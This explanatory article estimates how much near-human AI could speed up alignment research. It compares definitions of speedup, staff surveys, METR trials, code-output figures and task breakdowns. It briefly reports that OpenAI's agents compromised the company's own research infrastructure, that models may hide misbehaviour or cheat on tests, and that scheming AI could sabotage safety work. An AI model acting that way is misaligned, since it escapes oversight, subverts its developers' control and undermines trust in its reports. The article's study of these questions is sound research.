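# How much near-human AI could speed up alignment research, and what holding AI at that level would buy

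## What is being estimated, and which definition of speedup to use

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and of checking whether they do. AI systems now do a growing share of that work, including writing code, running experiments and, in some studies, proposing the methods. Estimates of how much this speeds up the research range from about 1.5 times to well over 10 times, in large part because people use "speedup" to mean different quantities.

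Much of alignment research is programming and experiments. For example, a researcher might train a small model to have a fault, such as flattering the user, and then try to remove it. Running such experiments means spreading jobs over many machines and watching for failures. Other researchers build evaluations, which test how often a model deceives people or gives in to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a neural network to find out how it produces its outputs. Theorists look for proofs and formal models. Some work involves forming concepts, such as deciding what would count as an AI "scheming" against its overseers. Researchers also have to judge the evidence, including the difficult question of whether a good result on today's models means anything for stronger ones.

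The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides these activities into empirical and conceptual research. He thinks empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Conceptual alignment research is harder to automate with confidence because the main check on it, people thinking it over, is weak. AI help varies along similar lines. In mid-2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude, the company's AI model, could match or beat skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still lagged far behind in choosing goals. Any single speedup for "alignment research" is therefore an average over activities that AI helps to very different degrees.

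Near-human AI does most research tasks about as well as a competent human researcher, but is not far beyond the best humans across the board. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a finer scale. On this scale, "3x AIs" are as useful to an AI company as having its staff run three times faster, and they feel about as smart as a fairly junior engineer. "10x AIs" feel like a median engineer at a top AI company. "Top-human-expert-dominating AI" beats the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while being at least twice as fast and within a factor of five on cost. Near-human AI sits roughly between the median engineer and the top expert. It has to be defined by the tasks it can do, because Greenblatt names capability levels by the speedup they produce, and using those labels to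 estimate the speedup would be circular.

A capability hold is a period in which developers stop raising general AI capability but go on using the systems they have. OpenAI went through something like a small, partial hold in the summer of 2026, after its agents had compromised the company's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In August it further restricted its strongest class of models, called Astra. Within a week, Astra's share of compute in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the compute this freed. Since restricting one model did little to reduce the total, a hold on general capability would have to cover all training compute.

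If AI speeds up alignment research before it becomes capable enough to be dangerous, a month spent at that level yields more research than a month spent earlier with weaker assistants. Six months at four times the pace of unaided researchers would produce two years' worth of their progress, while six months at 1.5 times would produce nine months' worth. That difference matters to a government or company deciding whether holding AI at that level is worthwhile. Carlsmith worries that AI labour could massively accelerate capabilities while safety work still depends on slow and scarce humans, who then run out of time. He also doubts that the world can manage a great deal of restraint, such as a sustained global pause. If only a little restraint is possible, much depends on how much alignment research AI can safely do in that time.

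### From the "alignment MVP" to the automated researcher

The best-known early version of this idea came in 2022 from Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI. Borrowing the start-up term "minimal viable product" (MVP), Leike proposed building a system just aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its successors, instead of solving alignment for arbitrarily powerful AI. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts. It could work faster than they do and try more things in parallel, and Leike thought that recognising a good idea is often easier than having one. Leike also warned that day-to-day empirical alignment work resembles other machine-learning research, so a system close in design to an alignment MVP might speed up AI development more than it speeds up alignment. Carlsmith later adopted the term but set a somewhat higher standard, requiring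 AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts.

OpenAI turned the proposal into a programme in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then use vast amounts of compute to run that researcher at scale and align much stronger systems step by step. It gave itself four years and promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by that July.

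Laboratories now announce broader targets. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can take on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced person several days. It aims for a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI connects this goal to safety by arguing that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. Anthropic still singles out alignment. In an account of experiments in which Claude searched for fixes to ten kinds of alignment failure, it writes that automating alignment research is becoming more important if safety work is to keep pace, and that the company might one day want Claude to align its stronger successors directly.

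It is unclear whether a general AI researcher would help alignment as much as it helps capabilities. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. For example, if a model hides its misbehaviour, it can be difficult to tell whether safety is improving. OpenAI says that it cannot assume progress in alignment will keep pace.

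### Greenblatt's four notions of uplift

Anthropic's April 2026 technical report on its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, included a survey in which staff reported a productivity gain of about 4x from using it. Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that nobody outside the company could tell what the figure meant, and distinguished four possible meanings.

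Suppose a company had to work without AI, or with only the AI of 2020, but all its employees became X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The serial labour acceleration, or "labour speedup", is the X that would leave the company as productive as it is now. A value of 4 means that AI is as useful as giving every employee four working hours for each hour they have now, with no burnout. Greenblatt prefers this measure to the alternatives, and estimated that it was nearer 1.5 than 4 at Anthropic.

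The definition is hard to apply to some of what developers now use AI for, such as generating training data and grading other models' answers in quantities that no human staff would attempt. One reader of Greenblatt's scale objected that the latest training methods might not work without AI, in which case even rather old models would already count as having more than doubled research labour. Greenblatt answered that the measure should cover only work that employees do or would typically do, and admitted that this makes it less precise. The same problem arises in alignment research. Anthropic had one Claude model read some 1,600 transcripts of other Claude agents for signs of cheating, and it is not obvious whether this was staff work done faster or work that staff would never have done.

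Parallel labour acceleration involves more people, whereas serial acceleration involves faster ones. The company grows X-fold overnight, the newcomers have the same mix of skills and knowledge of the company as the existing staff, and again nobody has AI. Greenblatt considers a given factor of this kind much less useful than the same factor of serial speed. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives the example of a robot factory, whose productivity will not double in ten minutes however many engineers join the team, because somebody has to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. The parallel figure for any given AI system is therefore higher than the serial one, and a company might need ten times the staff to match what three times the speed would give it.

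People do not seem to distinguish these two notions when asked. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. It asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR expected larger answers to the second question, since copies have to coordinate, but the survey did not clearly show this.

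Current work acceleration is how much longer a company would have taken to do exactly last week's work without AI. This is probably what most people picture when someone asks how much faster AI makes them, and it can be very large. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. But no engineer would have spent four years on those fixes, so the figure counts work that would have been left undone without AI. Anthropic says its survey asked about projects that staff would have been working on regardless, which should remove some of this effect. METR suspects that respondents to such surveys still count tasks that became worth doing only because of AI.

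The last of Greenblatt's notions, the fraction of work done by AI, is the easiest to count but the hardest to convert into anything else. It depends on what is included in the total. In October 2025, Greenblatt estimated in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, but perhaps close to 90% if scripts used once and thrown away were included. By May 2026, AI's share of merged code was above 80%. A 90% share would make people ten times as productive if coding were the whole job, directing the AI took no time, and the team wrote the same code as before, but none of these is true. OpenAI's statement that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday is a similar measure, since it records how long agents run, regardless of how useful their work is.

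### Speed, value and a worked example

METR (2026) gives a cleaner account of why the figures diverge. It separates the tasks people did before AI ("old tasks") from the tasks they choose once they have it ("new tasks"), and both of these from the value of what they produce. If people divide their time sensibly, the three measures fall in a fixed order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

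METR gives the example of an engineer who works an eight-hour day and produces four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change but not for a document, and the engineer switches to four documents and eight code changes. The old day's work would now take six hours, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two. The old-task figure is too low because it leaves out the benefit of switching towards work that AI has made faster, and the new-task figure is too high because it measures the time saved on a mix of work that the engineer wouldn't have chosen without AI.

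The bounds are close together in this case, but they move apart as AI speeds up some tasks more than others, which makes it harder to infer value from reported speed. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, and value depends equally on documents and code, the three gains become 67%, 124% and 200%. METR calls work that people take on only because AI has made it faster "Cadillac tasks". The ordering of the three gains depends on people knowing how much AI helps them with each task, and METR accepts that it could reverse in practice.

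A single team can honestly report very different speedups. Suppose each member of an alignment team works 40 hours a week. Before AI, each spent 20 hours coding and 20 hours on everything else (reading, planning experiments, interpreting results, meetings). With AI, each still spends 20 hours on everything else and 10 hours writing code by hand, but now spends the other 10 directing and checking coding agents. In those 10 hours, each researcher's agents produce what would have taken 90 hours by hand.

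AI therefore writes 90% of the code, if an hour of hand-coding always yields about the same number of lines. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 20 + 10 + 90 = 120 hours instead of 40, so the team is doing its current tasks three times as fast.

The labour speedup depends on what the code was for. Suppose 30 of the agents' 90 hours' worth of work went into code the experiments needed, and the other 60 into dashboards, tidier rewrites and extra checks that nobody would have written by hand. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, considers a case in which such code is 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. At 10%, those 60 hours are worth 6. The week is then worth 20 + 10 + 30 + 6 = 66 hours of unaided work, and a team without AI would have to work 1.65 times as fast to match it.

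| What the team reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 90 of 100 hours' worth | 90% |
| Speed on present tasks (current work acceleration) | 120 ÷ 40 | 3 times |
| Labour speedup | 66 ÷ 40 | 1.65 times |

Even 1.65 may be too high, because the calculation treats an extra hour's worth of code as a full substitute for an hour of thinking. Suppose instead that the two are worth most in combination, with value proportional to the square root of the product of code and everything else (METR's formula for its engineer). Then raising the week's useful code from 20 hours' worth to 46, with no extra thinking, gives a labour speedup of √(46/20), or about 1.5.

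The result depends mostly on how much of the new code is worth having. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that AI writing 90% of Anthropic's code would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code of very low value. A reader disagreed, arguing that good organisations review code before merging it, so the quality cannot have fallen that far, and that anything under four times would be surprising. In the example, if every line the agents wrote were as valuable as hand-written code, the labour speedup would be 3 on the simple sum and about 2.2 on the square-root rule. To reach 4, the agents would have to produce 130 hours' worth of useful code per researcher each week on the simple sum, and 310 on the square-root rule.

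### The speedup that a hold calculation needs

Research depends on more than labour. Experiments need computing power, training runs take days or weeks however quickly the code was written, and people have to check the results. Progress speedup is the factor by which results arrive faster after accounting for all these inputs, and it is normally smaller than the labour speedup. Confusing the two can make compatible claims look contradictory. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of its AI progress. In July, Kwa calculated from the company's figures on code output that its researchers were probably more than twice as productive. Both can be true, as Kwa notes, because by Greenblatt's rule of thumb a labour speedup of 2.83 with unchanged compute makes AI research and development only about 1.77 times faster. By the same rule, the example team's labour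 speedup of 1.65 would give a progress speedup of about 1.3.

Calculating what a capability hold would yield requires the progress speedup for alignment research specifically, relative to the baseline pace. The baseline pace is the rate of alignment progress that human researchers would make with no AI help, and a baseline year is one year of progress at that rate. A hold's yield in baseline years is its length in years multiplied by the progress speedup. Using the labour speedup instead would overstate the yield, because it would count research that was still waiting for compute or a reviewer. Using current work acceleration would overstate it further, because it would also count the dashboards.

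The baseline also needs some care, because the sources use different ones. Anthropic's survey compared Mythos Preview with having no AI models. Greenblatt's capability scale compares AI with the systems available to the public in January 2023, and the later post compares it with no AI or the AI of 2020. These differences are small next to the disagreement about the speedup itself. Using today's AI as the baseline makes a larger difference. If current systems already make alignment research go 1.5 times faster, and near-human AI would make it go 3 times faster, then a year at the near-human level would produce as much research as three years at the baseline pace, but only two years at the present pace.

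Nobody measures the progress speedup in alignment directly. Most published figures are about labour, and they mostly cover whole companies or research departments, counting capabilities and safety staff together. Chan and colleagues write that it is unclear whether productivity gains differ between safety and other teams, and they recommend that companies start tracking the two separately.

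## Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers now

The evidence on today's labour speedup consists of surveys of how much people think AI helps them, randomised trials that time their work, and records of how much they produce. None of it measures the labour speedup directly, and the most detailed figures come from one company, Anthropic.

### Surveys of staff

In February 2026, 16 Anthropic staff estimated how much more productive they were with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's newest model at the time. A reader of the Redwood Research post on Mythos quoted the results. The estimated gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, which would make people about 2.5 times as productive. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports a median of 2 times. Because the group was so small, excluding one answer of 700% would lower the mean to about 2.2 times.

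Anthropic also relied on its 16-person survey to judge whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several faults in the survey's design. Staff learned from the title and opening that their answers would help decide whether a stricter safety level applied. One heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. The lowest probability option was "unlikely", which covered everything under 50%. Anthropic sent follow-up messages only to the five people whose first answers implied more risk. These faults would lead staff to understate what the model could do. But METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, because developers in its trials had overestimated that effect.

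The fourfold gain reported for Claude Mythos Preview is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 people across Anthropic's research teams. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases. METR says the poll was taken on Slack, and Todd thinks it over-represents the people who use AI most. The two surveys drew on different groups, so the rise from 2.5 to 4 is a poor measure of how much better the newer model was.

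METR defined its terms more carefully when it surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. It asked in three ways how much AI multiplied the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median answer for speed was 3 times. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

Respondents estimated how many months their work would have taken without AI, and what fraction of its value they would have produced without AI. These answers should have matched. Someone who would have needed two months to do one month's work, for example, should also have said one half. The answers differed noticeably, which suggests that many people do not have a firm number in mind. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed gains in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could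 see the work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

The sample also has problems. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, though METR's staff and their contacts responded far more often. The people who finished the long survey on AI may have had unusual views about AI. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200.

The survey provides little evidence about alignment research. Its respondents included 71 researchers, but METR's write-up gives no separate figure for them and does not single out safety staff. The most relevant result is that METR's own employees, whose work is largely testing what AI systems can do and whether people can oversee them, reported the smallest gains in value of any subgroup METR studied. METR suggests that its staff lower their estimates because they know about its earlier findings, perhaps to the right level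 and perhaps too far. They may instead do different work, or have less room to switch to the tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the view that its staff's estimates are more accurate. If the nature of the work is the reason, the figures for software engineers would overstate the gain in at least some safety research.

### Randomised trials

METR's first trial, in early 2025, timed people's work rather than relying on their impressions. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

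The developers who were slowed down used models from the generation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models do speed developers up. The gap between what people believed and what METR measured is still relevant, because such beliefs have rarely been checked against measured times.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), which means they worked about 1.2 times as fast. The new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

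By then the method was failing. METR (2026) reports that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Among the developers who joined, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take a person twenty. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

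For example, suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each by hand and four and a half with AI, and two tasks that take twenty hours each by hand and two with AI. All ten would take 80 hours by hand and 40 with AI, a speedup of 2. If the developer withholds the two long tasks from the trial, the other eight take 40 hours by hand and 36 with AI, so the measured speedup is only about 1.1. The gain in value could still be less than twofold, since without AI the developer might never have bothered with the twenty-hour tasks.

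Developers also had trouble recording how long a task took when they ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy. Some reported that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote. METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound, and that it is very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

Each alternative METR has proposed has drawbacks. More people might follow the rules in shorter, better-paid experiments, but these would cover less of their normal work. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop people from withholding tasks AI is best at, but the result would depend on METR's choice of tasks. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would make task choice less of a problem. But even more people would refuse to take part, and the trial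 would be worse at detecting a real difference.

### Records of what staff produce

Records of past work can be used to estimate the speedup without asking anyone to give up AI. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher used transcripts of coding sessions to estimate how much time AI saved seven METR technical staff in January 2026. The estimates ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13 on the tasks for which they used agents, and the savings may have been larger for people who ran more agents at once. The researcher treats these numbers as soft upper bounds and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower, because people give agents many tasks of little value.

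Anthropic reports that the number of lines of code each contributor merged into its codebase per day stayed about constant from 2021 to 2024. It rose to 2.5 times that level by the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The company says it does not reward staff for writing more lines, but that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity.

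In the third quarter of 2026, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to an Anthropic stock-market filing covered in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the previous quarter, the multiple had risen only from 5.8 to 8. Part of the jump to 45 may come from how the code was counted. The earlier series divided merged code by the number of "active contributors", meaning anyone who had written code in the past twelve months, while the filing refers to code contributed per engineer.

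Anthropic has also started to publish a measure that does not depend on lines of code. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026). That figure is for August, and Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development puts the February share at under 1%. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and humans still supervise the work. Like the share of code written by AI, it is a fraction of work done and has no fixed relation to a speedup. If the work Claude led took no human time and AI gave no help with the rest, 26% would correspond to a speedup of only 1.35 times. In practice, the work Claude leads takes some human time, which lowers the speedup, and AI helps with the rest, which raises it.

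### Kwa's calculation from the code figures

Thomas Kwa's July estimate, which put the productivity gain of Anthropic's researchers at probably more than two, is an attempt to get from lines of code to a labour speedup. It starts from a formula that economists call a Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β (beta) is the share of their time that researchers spent on code before AI. Now suppose AI multiplies the amount of code by M and leaves the amount of other work unchanged. Dividing the new output by the old one cancels the term for other work, and the labour speedup U is

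U = M^β

Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people say are reasonable. With M = 8, U is 8^0.5, or 2.83. U depends heavily on β. It would be 1.9 if researchers spent 30% of their time on code and 4.3 if they spent 70%, and it falls below 2 whenever the share is less than a third.

The formula also assumes something about how readily code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If the price of code falls 1% relative to other work, people use about σ% more code relative to other work. When σ is zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, so more code is useless without more of the other work. When σ is high, either can easily replace the other. Cobb-Douglas is the case in between, with σ equal to 1.

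Nobody knows the right value of σ for AI research, so Kwa repeated the calculation with a more general formula that lets σ vary. In each case, code output rises eightfold and researchers divide their time to produce as much as possible.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Labour speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
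| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The overall benefit in the last column hardly changes because the eightfold rise in output already reflects how researchers have changed their use of time. If code is a poor substitute for thinking, researchers with fast coding tools will spend less time coding and more on everything else. For them to still produce eight times as much code, AI must have made each hour of coding more than 20 times as productive, and the time this frees is worth a lot. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend nearly all their time on it, so a modest gain per hour is enough to produce eight times the output.

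The agreement is partly luck. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the answer is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when M is about 7.4, and 8 is close to that value. The third-quarter figure of 45 is not, and putting it into the same formulas gives a labour speedup of 3.7 with σ at 0.5, 6.7 with σ at 1 and 12.2 with σ at 2. The lowest of these would require AI to make each hour of coding about 550 times as productive, which is hard to believe. More likely, a line of code now represents much less useful work than it did in 2024, so the newest and largest output figure is also the least informative about productivity.

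Even the eightfold figure has this problem. Kwa first adjusts for AI speeding up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, which lowers the estimated labour speedup to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they were allowed to use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code after adjusting for the extra lines, which lowers the labour speedup to between 1.84 and 2.08 times. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the growth since late 2025, because AI was already writing most of the code by then.

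Some of the extra code has little use. METR staff have used AI to diagram how the tasks in a project depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Kwa accepts that such work could lower the estimate further, as could any tendency for people to code more than they should because it has become fun. But the calculation also assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made other work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for the effect of coding agents alone.

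Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thinks this puts too much weight on one metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very low value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than 8 times. Under the square-root rule, that implies a labour speedup of about 1.6 times.

### The dispute over the fourfold gain

Greenblatt reached a similar number by a different method. In the April 2026 Redwood Research post that questioned Anthropic's survey, he put the labour speedup from the company's AI at about 1.55, or about 1.75 for research engineering alone. He called this a low-confidence, low-precision guess. He based it mainly on his belief that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in some detail would say something closer to 1.5 than to 4. Todd reports that the AI Futures team, which models AI timelines, has a similar estimate.

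The difference greatly affects forecasts. Greenblatt expected AI to fully automate coding in about four years, but wrote that he would shorten this to about 1.3 years if he came to believe the speedup was fourfold. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already further along than he had thought.

Todd gives an independent reason to doubt a very high figure. On METR's tests, Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time at tasks that take people 14 hours, but it reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about an hour. METR's tasks are also tidier than most research. Todd infers that the model could automate less than half of a researcher's work, which would make the researcher less than twice as productive. But this applies to Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview was clearly stronger.

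Known errors in surveys can account for most of the gap. Respondents to METR's survey reported a median gain of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in value. If Anthropic's staff were answering about speed, and the same proportions apply to them, their reported gain of 4 times becomes 1.9 to 2.7 times in value. The developers in METR's first trial also overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4, and correcting for that lowers the range to between 1.3 and 1.9, which includes Greenblatt's guess. Both corrections are uncertain, because Anthropic's poll did ask about projects staff would have worked on regardless, and its staff have far more practice with AI tools than the developers in METR's trial had. Still, staff could sincerely report a gain of 4 times even if the labour speedup were less than 2.

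For spring 2026, a speedup of about 1.5 to 2.5 times fits the evidence better than 4 times. Kwa's calculation supports the upper part of that range if most of the new code was worth having, and Greenblatt's and Rush's views support the lower part.

The models of autumn 2026 are stronger, but the evidence about them mostly concerns the pace of AI progress, not staff productivity. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI helps double that pace. In July, Anthropic judged that its new model Claude Opus 5 did not cross this threshold. In its August risk report, the company reached the same conclusion about its progress in general but was, according to SiliconANGLE, "less confident in this assessment" than before.

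According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR examined an unredacted version of the August report and calculated that the company's own figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of a doubling. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 9 November, Anthropic published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which said that the model did not meet the threshold but that this judgement was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

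These statements suggest that the labour speedup has risen since the spring, but they do not give its size. Progress can also speed up because of more compute, more staff or better ideas, and Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup it saw in 2025. The November decision rests partly on Anthropic's forecasts for future models, which are not public. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify those models or state how much acceleration is expected from them.

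### What carries over to alignment research

None of these sources reports safety staff separately, so applying the figures to alignment means judging which parts of the work resemble ordinary software development. The figures probably apply best to alignment engineering. Someone who builds evaluations or runs training experiments at an AI company writes much the same kind of code as colleagues in other teams, with the same models and shared systems. A present labour speedup of around 2 is a reasonable starting point for this work. Greenblatt's higher figure for research engineering is consistent with this, as is Anthropic's statement in April that its acceleration was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment".

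The rest of alignment research depends more on judgement, so faster coding helps it less. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck as staff produce more code. A safety team that runs five times as many experiments faces a similar problem, because someone still has to decide what the results mean.

Under Kwa's formula, the gain might vary between researchers depending on how much time they used to spend coding. With the same eightfold rise in code, and again assuming that AI helps with nothing else, a researcher who used to code for half the week becomes 2.8 times as productive. One who coded one day a week becomes 1.5 times as productive, and a theorist who spent a tenth of the time on code becomes 1.2 times as productive.

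## Estimating the speedup for each kind of alignment work

Kwa's formula leaves out AI's help with work other than coding. We can get a better estimate by dividing alignment research into parts, estimating a speedup for each, and adding up the time the parts would still take.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) describes a similar breakdown, which Anthropic used to estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI research. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. In August,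 Claude did none of the work with full autonomy, but it at least collaborated on more than 90%. An alignment team could grade its own tasks this way, but it would still have to estimate how much time AI saves on each one.

### What makes a kind of work easy to speed up

Carlsmith thinks the main question is how well people can evaluate the work. If they can tell good output from bad, they can use those judgments to train AI, or at least keep adjusting their methods until the output improves. He also describes a third type of research, which is easier to evaluate than empirical or conceptual research.

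In "number-go-up" research, researchers judge success by a metric. Some alignment research has this form, such as reducing how often a model cheats on its tests. Most empirical alignment research is closer to normal science. Researchers have to ask whether an experiment was well designed and what explains the result, but they can test an explanation by deriving new predictions from it. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle a question before people need to rely on the answer. Examples are working out how an AI system might come to threaten its developers, or assembling a "safety case", an argument from many pieces of evidence that a system is safe to use.

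Work can move from one type to another. When researchers first discussed AI that hides its aims during training, no model was capable enough to test the idea on, but later models were. Carlsmith also expects automated experiments to help with conceptual work indirectly. For example, AIs could run many trials to learn which forms of AI assistance help people better judge difficult arguments. Conceptual research also has the advantage that nobody has to wait for an experiment to finish.

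David Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) lists five properties that make a task easy to automate: results that are easy to check, a clear specification, fast feedback, plenty of training data, and few fields of knowledge to combine. These properties tend to occur together, so Africa sorts research into four categories.

| Category | Example from alignment | Africa's expectation in March 2026 |
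|---|---|---|
| Specified technical execution | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Nearly full automation within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for flattery | AI working alone for about a week at a time by mid-2027 |
| Formalisation | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | About 2 times, with no sudden jump within 18 months |
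| Strategic judgement | Deciding which research directions to pursue | Help at the margins; the last to be automated |

Africa thinks the main bottleneck in alignment research is formalisation rather than execution. In three of five research agendas, Africa's team stated that it had not yet found the right precise questions. If that is typical, AI could take over nearly all the execution and progress would still depend on somebody working out what to test.

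### Whether capability research speeds up more

Jan Wehner used the same properties to compare alignment with capability research in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (2026). He forecasts the order in which ten research areas will reach a tenfold speedup, but not the dates. A tenfold speedup means that AI lets a field do in one year what would take ten with current tools.

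Wehner scored five safety areas and five capability areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means the factor favours automation more. He gave the most weight to the quality of feedback and to whether labour rather than compute limits progress (2.5 each), followed by how far the work is routine engineering rather than insight (1.5) and how short its tasks are (1). He gave less weight to commercial incentives (0.5), the risk that scheming AI would sabotage the work (0.4) and the amount of training data (0.2). He skimmed papers in each area before scoring it, then averaged his scores with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving his own more weight.

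| Research area | Type | Feedback quality | Limited by labour, not compute | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model act as an agent) | Capability | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Training and running models efficiently | Capability | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Data generation | Capability | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Post-training methods | Capability | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
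| AI control (limiting the harm a disloyal AI could do) | Safety | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Pre-training algorithms | Capability | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Scalable oversight (using AI to help people check AI) | Safety | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

Four of the five capability areas rank above every safety area. The exception is pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, where progress depends heavily on compute. The capability areas average 6.4 and the safety areas average 5.2.

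The comparison depends heavily on the weights, as Wehner admits. Giving feedback quality no weight would shrink the gap between the averages from 1.24 points to 0.08. Safety research gains almost as much from needing less compute, but the weight on that factor would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 for safety to come out ahead. The scores also don't measure speedups, so a difference of one point could correspond to a few months or to many years.

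One commenter objected that near-human AI may well not be scheming, in which case alignment research might keep up with capabilities. Wehner replied that removing the scheming factor would not change his conclusion. His figures support this, since the gap falls only to about 0.9 points without it.

The commenter's other objection is harder to answer. Capability researchers want to know whether a change makes AI better at difficult tasks. Once models succeed at tasks lasting hours but fail at those lasting months, a direct test of an improvement may take months. Much alignment research can still use short tasks. Slow testing doesn't affect work on efficiency, which leaves the model's abilities unchanged, or pre-training, where researchers can measure how well a model predicts text. In other capabilities research, it could lower the feedback scores that put capabilities ahead of alignment.

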